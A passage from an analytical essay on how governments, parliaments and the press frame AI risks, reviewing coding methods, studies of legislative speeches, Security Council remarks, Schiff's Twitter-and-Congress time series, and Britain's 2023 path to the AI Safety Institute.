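Kappa is 0 when coders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. If the two coders agreed on 91% of passages and chance alone would produce 82% agreement, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, which indicates much weaker reliability than the 91% suggests.

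Chueri and Törnberg's lead coder and the model agreed on whether a speech concerned AI and work in 97.8% of 538 speeches (kappa 0.947). A second person read 190 speeches picked for their difficulty and agreed with the model on 85.8% of them (kappa 0.679), which is still respectable. A study of metaphors would probably have more of these difficult cases, since people disagree about what counts as a metaphor.

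A cheaper method is to count words, and for the four framings it works badly. The sentences below are invented.

| Sentence | Does a search for "existential" or "Pandora" find it? | Does the speaker assert the framing? |
|---|---|---|
| "AI poses an existential risk to humanity, and we need a treaty." | Yes | Yes |
| "A machine cleverer than all of us could leave nobody here to regulate it." | No | Yes |
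| "Once these models are on the internet, no law will get them back." | No | Yes |
| "I don't accept that AI is an existential risk to anyone." | Yes | No |
| "For our local newspapers, AI is an existential question." | Yes | No |
| "This bill won't open a Pandora's box, whatever the opposition claims." | Yes | No |

The search returns four sentences, only one of which asserts either framing, and misses two others that do. A person or a language model can code all six if the codebook requires them to record whether the speaker endorses the framing, rejects it or reports someone else's view.

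### Parliaments before and after ChatGPT

Comparing debates before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 can show how officials' talk about AI responds to events. In *When Politicians Talk AI*, Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared debates from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly. According to *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025), they used BERTopic software to group passages of similar meaning into topics, which two people then independently sorted into themes.

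Talk of AI rose steeply in all four legislatures after the release, and concerns about ethics and regulation drove most of the rise. But the priorities differed. Members of Congress emphasised defence, while Singapore's members connected AI with economic innovation and the workforce. The European Parliament concentrated on ethical governance. Swiss members talked about AI less than the others did, and mostly about regulating it.

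These results are better evidence of attention than of which dangers the speakers had in mind. A legislator speaking about "defence" might warn against Chinese AI, oppose autonomous weapons or ask for money to buy them. "Ethics and regulation" could cover both a biased hiring tool and human extinction. So the rise is weak evidence that legislators became more worried about any particular danger.

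A German study seems at first to contradict the finding. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer examined the narratives in European Parliament documents from 2020 to 2024, when the EU negotiated and adopted its AI Act. They found that the narratives hardly changed, even after ChatGPT's release, according to the Center for Advanced Internet Studies' *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Throughout the period, the Parliament mostly told stories with heroes and beneficiaries, in which people can govern AI effectively through coordinated regulation.

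Both findings can be true, because Suter and colleagues looked at how much members talked about AI and on which themes, whereas Goldmann and Plümer looked at the kind of story they told. If a parliament held 10 debates on AI in 2021 and 100 in 2024, and members told a story of successful control in 80% of the debates each year, attention would have risen tenfold without any change in the story. The two European findings are also consistent in substance, since members who emphasise ethical governance presumably think AI can be governed.

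For *Contrasting AI Narratives in Parliaments*, Goldmann hand-coded about 1,400 narratives in 18 documents from the European Parliament and 25 from the German Bundestag. In the preliminary results, "stories of control" are the most common type in both parliaments, followed by stories of rising in the European Parliament and stories of decline in the Bundestag.

A story of control is nearly the opposite of the Pandora's box frame, in which the technology escapes. A story of decline may be closer to that frame, but it could also be a German member saying that the country is losing its industry to American AI companies. Without the examples, one can't tell how many of the stories of decline concern AI doing harm.

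Chueri and Törnberg provide the broadest figures for the years since 2023. Parliamentary speeches that mention AI or related technologies remained a small share of all speeches, rising from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. The share of these speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%, so a little under 0.6% of all speeches in 2026 were about AI and work.

### AI as a security matter in the United States

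Suter and colleagues' finding that Congress emphasised defence fits a more detailed study of American texts. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) applied 30 codes to 25 texts from government bodies, expert groups and the media. Securitization means persuading an audience to treat an issue as a matter of security, often as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures.

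Researchers who coded official documents on AI distinguish between presenting it as a threat and presenting it as a risk. In the first, an enemy endangers the country and the government must act urgently, perhaps outside the normal rules. In the second, the harm is a future possibility without a clear enemy, and the government manages it through precautions and regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 20.32% of the researchers' codes were for regulation and 1.60% for militarization. In the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, the figures were 3.34% and 10.67%. The commission referred to China 696 times.

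Some government texts therefore gave priority to foreign adversaries, and others to a mixture of manageable risks. Danger to humanity as a whole appeared mainly in texts by experts, such as the 2023 statement on extinction and the joint statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells noticed that the scientists repeatedly used the word "catastrophic", with an urgency they did not find in domestic government documents. But not all experts agreed. In a widely read 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, described the "free world" as in danger and China as the threat.

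The code "catastrophic" occurred alongside "control" 41 times and alongside "regulation" 19 times, but never alongside "militarization". "Adversary" occurred alongside "militarization" 18 times and alongside "regulation" once. So the danger a writer names does go with a particular kind of remedy, at least in these 25 texts. This could be because frames shape policy, or because a security commission's job is to write about enemies and armies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that institutional mandates explain much of the difference. Texts from the first Trump administration leaned towards threats and those from the Biden administration towards risks, but they call this evidence on whether the president's politics mattered inconclusive, partly because one of Trump's own executive orders leaned towards risk.

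The sample is limited because the researchers picked the 25 texts, which range from a State Department speech to CNN articles. Their account of the method includes no figure for agreement between coders. Both researchers work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which also funded the study, so they have a professional interest in how governments describe such risks. Still, they prefer to manage AI through ordinary regulation with less talk of emergency, which is a milder approach than one might expect from that employer.

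### State committees

American states have done much of the country's legislating on AI, and many first set up committees to study it. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 states had such a committee and that 18 had published a report. They coded every explicit mention of a risk in the 18 reports, using the categories of the AI Risk Repository, a list of more than 700 risks compiled from 65 earlier documents. They counted "there is a risk that individual data is leaked" but not "data privacy is important". The table compares how many of the reports mentioned each risk with how many of the 65 documents did.

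| Risk | State reports | Research documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 61% | 63% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 50% | 17% |
| Lack of transparency | 50% | 33% |
| False or misleading information | 44% | 37% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| Loss of human agency | 5% | 33% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |

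Of the 18 committees, 61% is 11, and the 16% given for cyberattacks is 3. Migineishvili and colleagues also give the cyberattack figure as 13%, but no whole number of committees out of 18 comes to 13%, so 16% is more likely to be right. Discrimination ranked first, and no committee raised the possibility that an AI system might pursue its own goals.

The committees also wrote more about benefits than risks. Migineishvili and colleagues gave each report a score from 0 to 2 for how fully it discussed the benefits of AI in a given sector, and another for the risks. The reports' scores for government services totaled 30 out of a possible 36 for benefits and 21 for risks. No committee mentioned any risk in agriculture.

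Extinction and loss of control may not have come up because the committees never considered them or thought them far-fetched. These dangers may also have been outside the committees' job. Wisconsin's committee, for example, was a task force on the workforce, and a state government may reasonably think that it can do something about biased hiring software and little about superintelligence. The choice of contributors probably mattered too. New Jersey's committee listed 35 outside contributors, of whom 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and 3 from civic groups. The reports' dates are another reason for caution in interpreting the omission, since most are from 2023 to 2025 and Vermont's is from 2020.

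The comparison with research is also less even than it looks in the table. The 65 documents are in the repository because they classify AI risks, so they list a lot of them, while a committee has many other things to write about. But the committees matched the researchers on discrimination and misinformation, so their silence on AI's goals isn't just a result of writing less about risk.

Illinois's committee likened generative AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and Massachusetts's likened AI to the space race. Many committees also described AI as unstoppable, as do people who think Pandora's box is already open, but the committees drew an optimistic conclusion. New Jersey's committee argued that the state should not wait until people understood generative AI better, because the longer it delayed adoption, the harder adoption would become.

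### African governments

African governments put development first even more consistently. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) covers 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026 by ten African states and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union. Iluobe and Selvan read each text in full and coded it by hand because the texts were too few and too varied for software.

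All thirteen countries' strategies scored "high" for presenting AI as a tool of economic development. Attention to safety varied much more, from high in Nigeria and Morocco to low in six countries, including Egypt and Senegal. The dangers governments discussed were near-term ones: disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little discussion of the concentration of power, the erosion of democracy, dependence on foreign technology or the risks of the most advanced systems.

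That last finding may be slightly too strong, because they also report that Kenya's strategy describes "data colonialism" and the power of platforms as problems. Both are forms of dependence and concentrated power, although the Kenyan government seems to mean today's technology companies, not a future AI system.

Safety scores varied with the type of text. Ethiopia's strategy scored "medium to high", but its speeches scored "low". Nigeria's score also fell, from "high" in its strategy to "medium" in its speeches. A long strategy has room for a chapter on risk, while a speech opening a technology conference does not. A researcher who had read only one kind of text would have rated these governments differently. Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies tend to promise more than governments can carry out. They also give no figure for agreement between coders, which matters because the line between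 "medium" and "high" is a matter of judgment.

They think AI safety can look like a luxury to a government short of hospitals and power stations, but that this isn't a complete explanation, since disinformation and the misuse of surveillance are already happening in Africa. Both points seem right, and the second fits their results, because the dangers African governments do mention are largely these.

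Officials often warn about falling behind on AI, but coding schemes tend not to count this as a danger. Iluobe and Selvan open their essay with such a warning from the Ethiopian prime minister, Abiy Ahmed: "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI". Eleven of the 18 American state committees gave economic growth as a reason for their work, often in terms of keeping a competitive edge. Chueri and Törnberg count talk of competitiveness as seeing an opportunity in AI, and Iluobe and Selvan count it as an emphasis on development. If researchers coded the fear of falling behind as a danger, it might well come first in many of these texts.

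### Five passages from the Security Council

On 24 September 2025 the UN Security Council held a high-level debate on AI. The table codes passages from five speakers to illustrate the method. These contrasting passages do not show which views were common in the chamber. The wording comes from the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

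| Speaker | Framing | Danger named | Remedy proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist, invited to brief the Council | Existential risk, asserted without the word; also irreversibility, as in Pandora's box | AI operating "irreversibly outside of anyone's control", misuse, concentrated power | Safety research, international red lines, ways to verify agreements |
| Lee Jae Myung, president of South Korea | None of the four: AI as a tiger cub | A predator that "devours us"; disinformation, terrorism and cyberattacks | Common global norms; stopping the technology is unrealistic |
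| Michael Kratsios, White House science adviser | Existential risk, rejected | Overregulation and central control, which could help tyrants | Spread American AI; no global governance by international bodies |
| Representative of Russia | Existential risk, asserted | A race between rival states that neglects safety | Coordination by the UN, but not by the Security Council |
| Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, president of Somalia | None of the four: "digital colonialism" | Dependence on technology and data held abroad | Partnerships with the African Union, data sovereignty, local innovation |

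A search for "existential" would find the Russian and American passages but miss Bengio's, even though he described the danger most fully. It would also find a remark by Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, who agreed that AI is "an existential threat" as well as a great opportunity, then compared overreliance on it to letting a muscle waste away. The UN's press summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, opens by attributing to "speakers" in general the view that misuse of AI could pose "an existential threat to humanity". Anyone who coded the summary instead of the speeches would attribute that view to every speaker.

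The texts also need checking. The UN made the transcript with speech-recognition software, which turned Yoshua Bengio into "Joshua Vencio" and the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, into "Schouw" and later "Suu Kyi". Software that sorted passages by speaker would have trouble with these errors.

Other readers could reasonably code some of these passages differently. Lee borrowed the tiger cub metaphor from Geoffrey Hinton and said that the cub might also grow into a beloved companion. A strict coder would not count this as a gray rhino because, although the animal is large and in plain sight, Lee did not say that it was likely to attack or that anyone was neglecting it. A looser coder might count it, and might also treat Lee's remark that nobody can realistically reverse technological progress as a sign of the Pandora's box frame. Somalia's warning of "digital colonialism" is arguably closer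 to a gray rhino, since its president described a familiar pattern that is already under way.

Of the two speakers who said that AI poses an existential risk, Bengio asked the Council's members for substantial oversight of AI development, while the Russian representative argued that the Council was the wrong place for the subject because Western states are over-represented there. The danger Russia described, a race in which rivals neglect safety, is nearly the same one that Ding Xuexiang had called a gray rhino at Davos eight months earlier.

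### How often the four framings appear

None of these studies reports a count for black swans, gray rhinos or Pandora's box, so they don't show whether officials use one more often than another or whether use has grown. The speakers in the Security Council transcript used none of the three terms.

There are a few partial figures for existential risk. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells separate danger to all humanity from danger to one nation, but some of the texts they place in the all-humanity group warn of global harms well short of extinction. The closest state-report category, AI pursuing its own goals, scored zero. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) mentions a study of AI news that treats existential risk as a separate narrative, alongside effective accelerationism, immediate societal risks and a balanced view of risks. That study covers journalists' coverage, so it doesn't show how much attention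 policymakers give to extinction.

One reason for the gap is that metaphor researchers rarely share a codebook. Stone (2026) writes in *Narrative Frames* that they often create new categories for each group of texts, which makes their results hard to compare, and that they disagree about what a frame is. Stone proposes 49 standard metaphor frames for debates about AI, derived by sorting 685 metaphors from an existing database and checking the result against 82 earlier studies. Stone has not yet published counts from AI debates using these frames.

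Coders could learn more from the four framings by recording the assumptions behind them as well as the words. For each danger in a speech, they would note how probable the speaker thinks it is, whether the speaker says people are neglecting it, whether the damage could be undone, and whether it threatens humanity as a whole. Bengio said that governments should plan for loss of control even if its probability is small, and that it could be irreversible and endanger everyone. Those answers rule out a gray rhino and point to existential risk, whatever words Bengio chose. This approach would also catch the invented sentence about models that no law can get back. But it would mix literal beliefs about a danger with metaphors for it, so coders would need a separate column for figures of speech.

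### Why frequency is not influence

How often a metaphor appears in official speeches does not show how much it matters, because what politicians say depends partly on their position. If gray rhinos appeared in 30% of official speeches on AI and black swans in 3%, it would not follow that gray rhinos matter ten times as much. Chueri and Törnberg found that roughly nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear view of AI's effect on work presented it as a threat, while parties of the right mostly saw an opportunity. Even after allowing for party family, country and year, members of governing parties were more likely to talk of opportunity and investment, and opposition members of threats and regulation. The threat frame is therefore most common among politicians who do not control the budget, and it could become more frequent in a parliament simply because a left-wing party lost an election.

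The frames in the speeches also correlate with the remedies proposed, but the correlation doesn't show which came first. Speeches about threats to workers mostly called for regulation, and speeches about opportunities mostly called for investment. The frame may have persuaded members, or they may have used it to justify what they already wanted, like the members of Congress who cited Munich and Vietnam in 1991. Across all the speeches, 55.2% of the proposals that Chueri and Törnberg counted were for investment and other ways of enabling AI, and 21.8% were for regulation or restriction. These figures are a good description of what parliaments were asking for, but they don't measure spending.

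A rare frame can matter a great deal if the right person uses it. If one finance minister privately thinks of AI as a gray rhino and sets aside money for it, that could affect policy more than a hundred speeches by backbenchers, and no content analysis of public texts would detect it. A phrase that every delegation repeats, however, may be mostly a courtesy. Several speakers at the Security Council, including the foreign minister of Algeria and the vice-president of Yemen, called AI a "double-edged sword", an image that seems compatible with almost any policy.

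Finally, ChatGPT gave legislators a reason both to make speeches about regulation and to regulate, so the two would have increased together even if nobody had listened to the speeches. ChatGPT reached the four legislatures that Suter and colleagues studied at the same time, and they described AI differently, but they differ in so many other ways that a difference in their laws could have many causes.

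## Does public or media framing come before policy attention?

If a framing influences officials, it should appear in public debate before they take up the danger it describes. Checking this requires dated records of what the public, journalists and politicians said. Daniel Schiff, who also co-ran the email experiment on state legislators, compiled such records for AI in the United States in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024). He wanted to know whether Congress talks more about AI when the public does, and whether this depends on how the public frames it.

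### Five million tweets and three frames

Schiff collected 4,895,518 public messages on Twitter (now X) with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, all from January 2017 to December 2019. AI was a minor subject in Congress at the time. Members sent about 1.1 million tweets over the three years, and only 291 of the 612 members who tweeted mentioned AI.

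A keyword search sorted the texts into three frames. Words such as "growth" and "startup" marked the innovation frame, "bias" and "privacy" the ethics frame, and "China", "arms race" and "Sputnik" the competition frame. A text counted under a frame if it contained at least one of that frame's keywords, so it could count under several. This works better for tweets than for newspaper articles. More than 90% of the *Times* articles counted as innovation, presumably because most long articles contain words like "change", "business" and "potential".

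The ethics list also included "threat", "fear" and "humanity". A tweet calling AI a threat to humanity would have counted as ethics, along with complaints about privacy, racist software and unemployment. These data therefore cannot show whether extinction warnings had a separate effect on Congress.

### How the two methods work

Two series that both grow over time will look related even if they have nothing to do with each other. The usual fix is differencing, which means comparing changes instead of totals. Suppose the public sends 30,000, 31,000 and 35,000 messages in three successive weeks, and Congress sends 6, 6 and 9. The analyst checks whether the larger increase in public messages (4,000 instead of 1,000) coincides with the larger increase in messages from Congress (3 instead of 0).

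Attention also has momentum, since a hearing this week produces some leftover tweets next week. ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, is a family of models that allows for both problems. The autoregressive part lets this week resemble previous weeks, the integrated part is the differencing, and the moving-average part lets last week's unexplained surprise carry over. Schiff ran an ordinary regression and used ARIMA to model its errors:

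Congress's tweets this week = a + b × public messages this week + error

The number b gives the extra tweets from Congress that go with each extra public message.

A regression like this handles two groups at a time, and the analyst has to decide in advance which one is the possible cause. Vector autoregression (VAR) has one equation for each group, in which the group's count this week depends on all three groups' counts in earlier weeks. Schiff's version uses the previous two weeks. The analyst can then simulate a sudden jump in public messages and trace the model's predictions for Congress and the *Times* over the following weeks.

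### What moved together

In a week when public messages rose by one standard deviation, roughly a typical swing, Congress sent 1.49 more AI tweets than the baseline of 6.66, a 22.4% increase. The table gives the results for each frame, and its last column shows the range of increases that fits the data, calculated from the published probabilities.

| Frame | Congress's usual tweets a week | Extra tweets | Rise | Probability if there were no link | Rough range |
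|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 | 8% to 37% |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 | 4% to 36% |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 | −5% to 31% |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 | −18% to 25% |

Schiff concludes that public discussion of AI in general or of innovation influences Congress, but that discussion of ethics or competition does not. The first finding has better support than the second. The ranges for ethics and competition both include a rise of 20%, so the data can't rule out that all three frames had the same effect. Congress sent so few tweets on these subjects that an effect would have been hard to detect.

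The percentages may also be a little high. Congress's 1,477 tweets over 157 weeks average 9.4 a week, not 6.66, so 1.49 extra tweets would be a rise of about 16%. Schiff does not explain the difference. Either way, the effect is one or two extra tweets a week from the whole of Congress.

Congress's AI tweets were less strongly linked to press coverage than to public messages. A one-standard-deviation rise in *Times* articles on AI was associated with 13.1% more AI tweets from Congress. In the VAR, public messages accounted for 9 to 10% of the variation in Congress's AI tweets, and the *Times* for 4 to 5%.

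Congress still took up the ethics frame, which went from almost none of its AI tweets in 2017 to about half by the end of 2019, overtaking innovation. Among the public, the share rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%. Members must have got most of this interest from somewhere other than people tweeting under #AI, perhaps from researchers, campaign groups, their own committees or the press. The *Times*'s share of articles with ethics words rose from about 70% to more than 90%. The weekly models are badly suited to testing whether the press influenced Congress, because differencing removes slow growth. If three years of coverage gradually changed how members thought about AI, differencing would remove most of that effect too. This limitation matters for risk metaphors, which probably work by repetition if they work at all.

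### Before, or at the same time?

The regression compares Congress and the public within the same week, so it can't show that the public went first. When Schiff used only public messages from one, two or three weeks earlier, the link shrank and was no longer significant.

Schiff argues that public attention leads Congress's because a rise in public messages went with 22.4% more tweets from Congress, while a rise in Congress's tweets went with only 2.4% more public messages. But the two results have similar p-values (0.003 and 0.002), as expected if they were the same correlation measured in both directions. Much of the gap in percentages probably arises because Congress's small weekly count varies far more, in proportion, than the public count of about 31,000.

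The VAR should be better evidence on timing because it uses data from earlier weeks, and it also shows the public leading Congress. However, Schiff reports "orthogonal" responses, a standard adjustment that assigns any movement the groups share within a week to whichever group the analyst lists first. If the public was listed first, some of its apparent lead comes from the same-week link. Schiff also used Granger tests to check whether one group's past helps predict another's future beyond what the other's own past predicts. These also suggested that the important influence happens within the same week.

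So the study is good evidence that Congress and the public talked about AI at the same time, and thin evidence that Congress followed.

Outside events could also explain the shared timing. Schiff's view that few such events would bring AI to either group's attention, except through the media or each other, seems optimistic. In February 2019, for example, President Trump signed an executive order on AI, which gave both groups a reason to tweet about AI in the same week. Events still move opinion and politics together. In September 2026, IAPP reported that members of both parties were proposing AI policies amid worries about developers losing control of their models, after several high-profile cyber incidents. Extinction warnings and congressional activity probably both rose that month.

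Tweets are also a rough measure of attention. Schiff cites research showing that politicians' priorities on Twitter resemble those in their press releases and in parliament, which supports using tweets to identify the subjects they choose. But tweeting about a subject takes far less of a member's time than holding a hearing on it. The study's "public" is also unrepresentative. Twitter users tend to be younger, more urban, better educated and more often male than the population, and people who use #AI are presumably more interested in AI than most. Barberá and colleagues, whom Schiff cites, found in 2019 that the general public did not lead Congress across 100 policy topics, though attentive groups had a modest effect. Schiff's result may also reflect an attentive group rather than the general public.

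### Press and parliament in Germany

German political scientists studied the same years but included institutions that Schiff left out. They coded 1,035 statements about AI from the Bundestag, two newspapers and a government consultation, dating from November 2017 to November 2019. For each statement, they recorded the policy problem it concerned and the tool it favoured, such as regulation or investment. They compared how often speakers in each setting linked a given problem with a given tool.

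Speakers in all three places focused on much the same problems, including technology, commerce and education, but disagreed about what to do. The most prominent tools in the newspapers were regulation and action by companies and other private bodies, while in parliament they were investment and information. If an advocate gets a danger into the newspapers, parliament may therefore take it up with a different remedy.

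Newspaper and parliamentary discussions became more alike after the government adopted its national AI strategy in autumn 2018, mainly because both gave regulation more attention. The researchers call this evidence tentative, and they compared only two periods, before and after the strategy. They think the strategy probably explains the increased interest in regulation. If so, a government decision changed what the press and parliament discussed, the reverse of what a theory of media influence predicts. The study also had no measure of agreement between coders, and it coded policy problems rather than risk framings.

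### Since ChatGPT

All of this evidence predates ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found significantly more language of danger and warning in news coverage after ChatGPT's release, including more mentions of "AI risks" with no explanation of what they are. Schiff notes that an "AI safety" frame with elements of existential risk has also become more common in the 2020s, but did not test it.

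Politicians don't seem to have followed the press automatically. CAIS reported that the European Parliament's stories about AI hardly changed over the same period. In Sweden, *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined 74 newspaper opinion pieces about AI published up to October 2023, 31 by academics and 14 by politicians. Some writers argued that AI could threaten humanity, but none of the politicians did. Academics raised the danger in the press first, as one would expect if they were setting the agenda. But the study did not check whether politicians took it up later, so it doesn't show that academics influenced them.

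No time-series study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test whether extinction or safety framing comes before policy attention. The large recent datasets don't answer the question either. Chueri and Törnberg have exact dates for 1.5 million speeches, but they study AI and work, and they group the speeches by year. That leaves four data points, one covering only four months, which is too few to show which of two series moved first. Suter and colleagues compared parliamentary frames before and after ChatGPT, but without a matching series for the press.

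### A direct test of the four framings

A better study would need texts from both the press and officials. For the press, it could use a collection like the 293,729 mainstream articles on generative AI from January 2022 to July 2025 that the European Commission's research centre analysed (JRC, 2025). For officials, it could use dated speeches, hearings, written questions and bills from many parliaments over the same period. Starting in January 2022 would give almost a year of data before ChatGPT's release.

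For each danger described, coders would record the writer's assumptions separately from any figure of speech, as they could with speeches. The researchers could then ask whether calling something a "gray rhino" has any effect beyond that of calling it "a likely danger we are ignoring."

The outcome needs the most care. If the researchers counted only how often officials used the same words, they would be measuring imitation. They should instead count official activity on the remedies that each framing suggests:

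| Framing in the press | Official activity that should rise afterwards |
|---|---|
| Gray rhino | Hearings and bills on known harms, with deadlines |
| Black swan | Incident response, backups, stress tests |
| Pandora's box | Licences, moratoriums, limits on publishing model weights |
| Existential risk | Safety research, international agreements |

A framing matters if its own row rises more than the others. If all four rows rose equally after warnings about extinction, the more likely explanation would be that everyone was paying more attention to AI. Because the table allows sixteen pairings of framing and remedy, the researchers should publish their predictions beforehand, as Hoes and Gilardi did.

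Laws would be a poor measure for testing whether framing comes before policy attention. ETO's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, and sorts them by the risks and harms they address. But most come from the annual defence authorisation acts, so Congress passes them in batches on a schedule that has little to do with the news. They would be more useful for studying the link between policy attention and decisions.

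Weekly counts are best because monthly counts hide the order of events. According to JRC, press coverage of generative AI peaked in May 2023. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction on 30 May, after nearly all of that month's articles, but a monthly count would group the statement with the peak.

Weekly data would be sparse, though. The 19,411 speeches that Chueri and Törnberg's search terms found amount to about 15 per parliament per month. If one in twenty used a particular framing, each parliament would have fewer than one such speech a month. The researchers would have to pool many parliaments. They would also have to look for effects several months later as well as the following week, since committees plan hearings well ahead.

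Pooling data from several countries would also help with the problem of third causes that affect both media coverage and policy attention. ChatGPT reached most countries at once, but newspapers in some gave the extinction statement much more space than newspapers in others. Researchers could compare parliaments within the same week, which removes the effect of anything that influenced them all equally, and test whether those with heavier coverage at home later spent more time on safety research and treaties. Local events could still mislead them, because a national scandal can increase both press coverage and parliamentary debate. They could reduce this problem by recording major AI incidents in each country and testing whether parliamentary attention predicted later coverage.

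## Extinction warnings and government responses

Studying one government closely shows the order of events better than counting speeches in many parliaments. Britain is a good case because, within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, its government hosted the first international summit on AI safety and set up the first state institute for testing advanced models. Scientists and company heads were warning about human extinction in the same months, but ministers took some of their decisions before the warnings appeared, so the warnings can't explain all of them.

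### The order of events in 2023

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, is the source for much of the sequence below. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their largest models for six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

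| Date | Event | Before or after the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Before both |
| 13 March 2023 | British ministers announce a taskforce on foundation models | Before both |
| 22 March | Open letter calls for a pause | First warning |
| 29 March | British white paper (policy proposal) leaves AI to existing regulators | A week after the letter |
| 24 April | Ministers fund the taskforce | Before the extinction statement |
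| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Six days before the extinction statement |
| 30 May | Extinction statement | Second warning |
| June | Sunak announces a summit; the taskforce turns to safety research | After both |
| 13 September | Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quotes the extinction statement | After both |
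| 1–2 November | Summit at Bletchley Park; the taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute | After both |

Foundation models are large systems, like the one behind ChatGPT, that people can use for many tasks. The government first announced the taskforce in a review of foreign and defence policy, which RUSI's *How Refreshing?* dates to 13 March. The pause letter came out nine days later, so neither warning can explain why the government created the taskforce.

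UK ministers gave economic reasons for the taskforce. In *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, published on 24 April, they promised national capability in a strategic technology, better public services and faster growth, starting with pilot projects in the public sector. They also mentioned safety, but largely as a way to win the trust that would get businesses and the public to use AI.

By June the taskforce had a different purpose. The UK government announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that the taskforce would lead "vital AI safety research". Hogarth had signed the pause letter. In November ministers turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute and asked it "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The warnings may well help explain this change.

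In the same few weeks, however, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, resigned from Google to speak freely about the risks. Sunak then met the three company heads on 24 May. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) presented the meeting as a discussion of safe and responsible development. The participants discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to a Reuters report in the Inquirer, *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023). The existential framing had therefore appeared in a joint statement involving the prime minister before the Center for AI Safety published its own statement.

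All three company heads signed the extinction statement. Ritchie and colleagues report that the three also used their meeting with Sunak to argue that Britain could lead an international summit. Lobbying and framing are hard to separate here because the same people described the danger and proposed the remedy. Sunak might have liked the idea of hosting the world's leading AI companies even if he had thought extinction far-fetched.

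The idea of an AI summit also predated the warnings. In 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed holding one in London by the end of 2019, on the ethical use of AI. The committee thought the real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. Five years later Sunak held a summit on the most advanced systems. This fits Kingdon's account of policy entrepreneurs, in which a solution can exist for years before it is attached to a problem.

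ChatGPT alone may not explain the change in policy. In March 2023, four months after its release, Sunak's ministers wrote that it would be "premature" to regulate the models behind it. Extinction imagery had also had little effect before there was a striking product. In 2019 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would mean helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators" sent to cull the human race, but no policy immediately followed. The combination of the two may have mattered, but two cases can't show this, and the government may just have needed a few more months to react to ChatGPT.

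The response was also narrower than campaigners wanted. *Taking control* (2023), a paper published before the summit, included a scale for judging its outcome. To reach "adequate", everyone at the summit had to acknowledge that continued development posed an extinction risk and agree in principle to limit the scaling of models. The Bletchley Declaration, which China and the United States both endorsed, mentioned "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but neither extinction nor limits on scaling, so it was insufficient by the campaigners' own test.

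Sunak did not propose binding rules either. In a speech a week before the summit, he argued that companies should not mark "their own homework" but said that Britain would not rush to regulate. He chose research and diplomacy, two of the remedies proposed for existential risk, without the limits on development that are often proposed alongside them.

### Cheung's account of a crisis

*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) gives ideas a larger role in explaining British policy, treating them as a force in policymaking alongside competing actors and interests. Cheung argues that the release of well-known generative models spread concern about existential threats, and policymakers perceived a crisis. They changed their approach in response to that crisis and to the framing of AI as a threat to the public interest of all humanity. Cheung concludes that the power to set the agenda on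 digital policy is emerging as a distinct kind of power that could improve or worsen the effects of digital technology.

The taskforce's change of purpose supports this argument. But Ritchie and colleagues write that Britain "maintained a hands-off approach to regulation" in the same period. Both descriptions are fair, because the government built a new institution and took up a new diplomatic role while existing regulators went on supervising AI where people used it, as the white paper had proposed. The British case therefore doesn't show that extinction warnings produce new regulation.

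Ritchie and colleagues have a stake in this account. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which organised a conference with the institute in 2024, and they recommend a regulator for the most advanced systems. It is unsurprising, then, that they emphasise how little regulation followed, though the absence of a law is easy to check.

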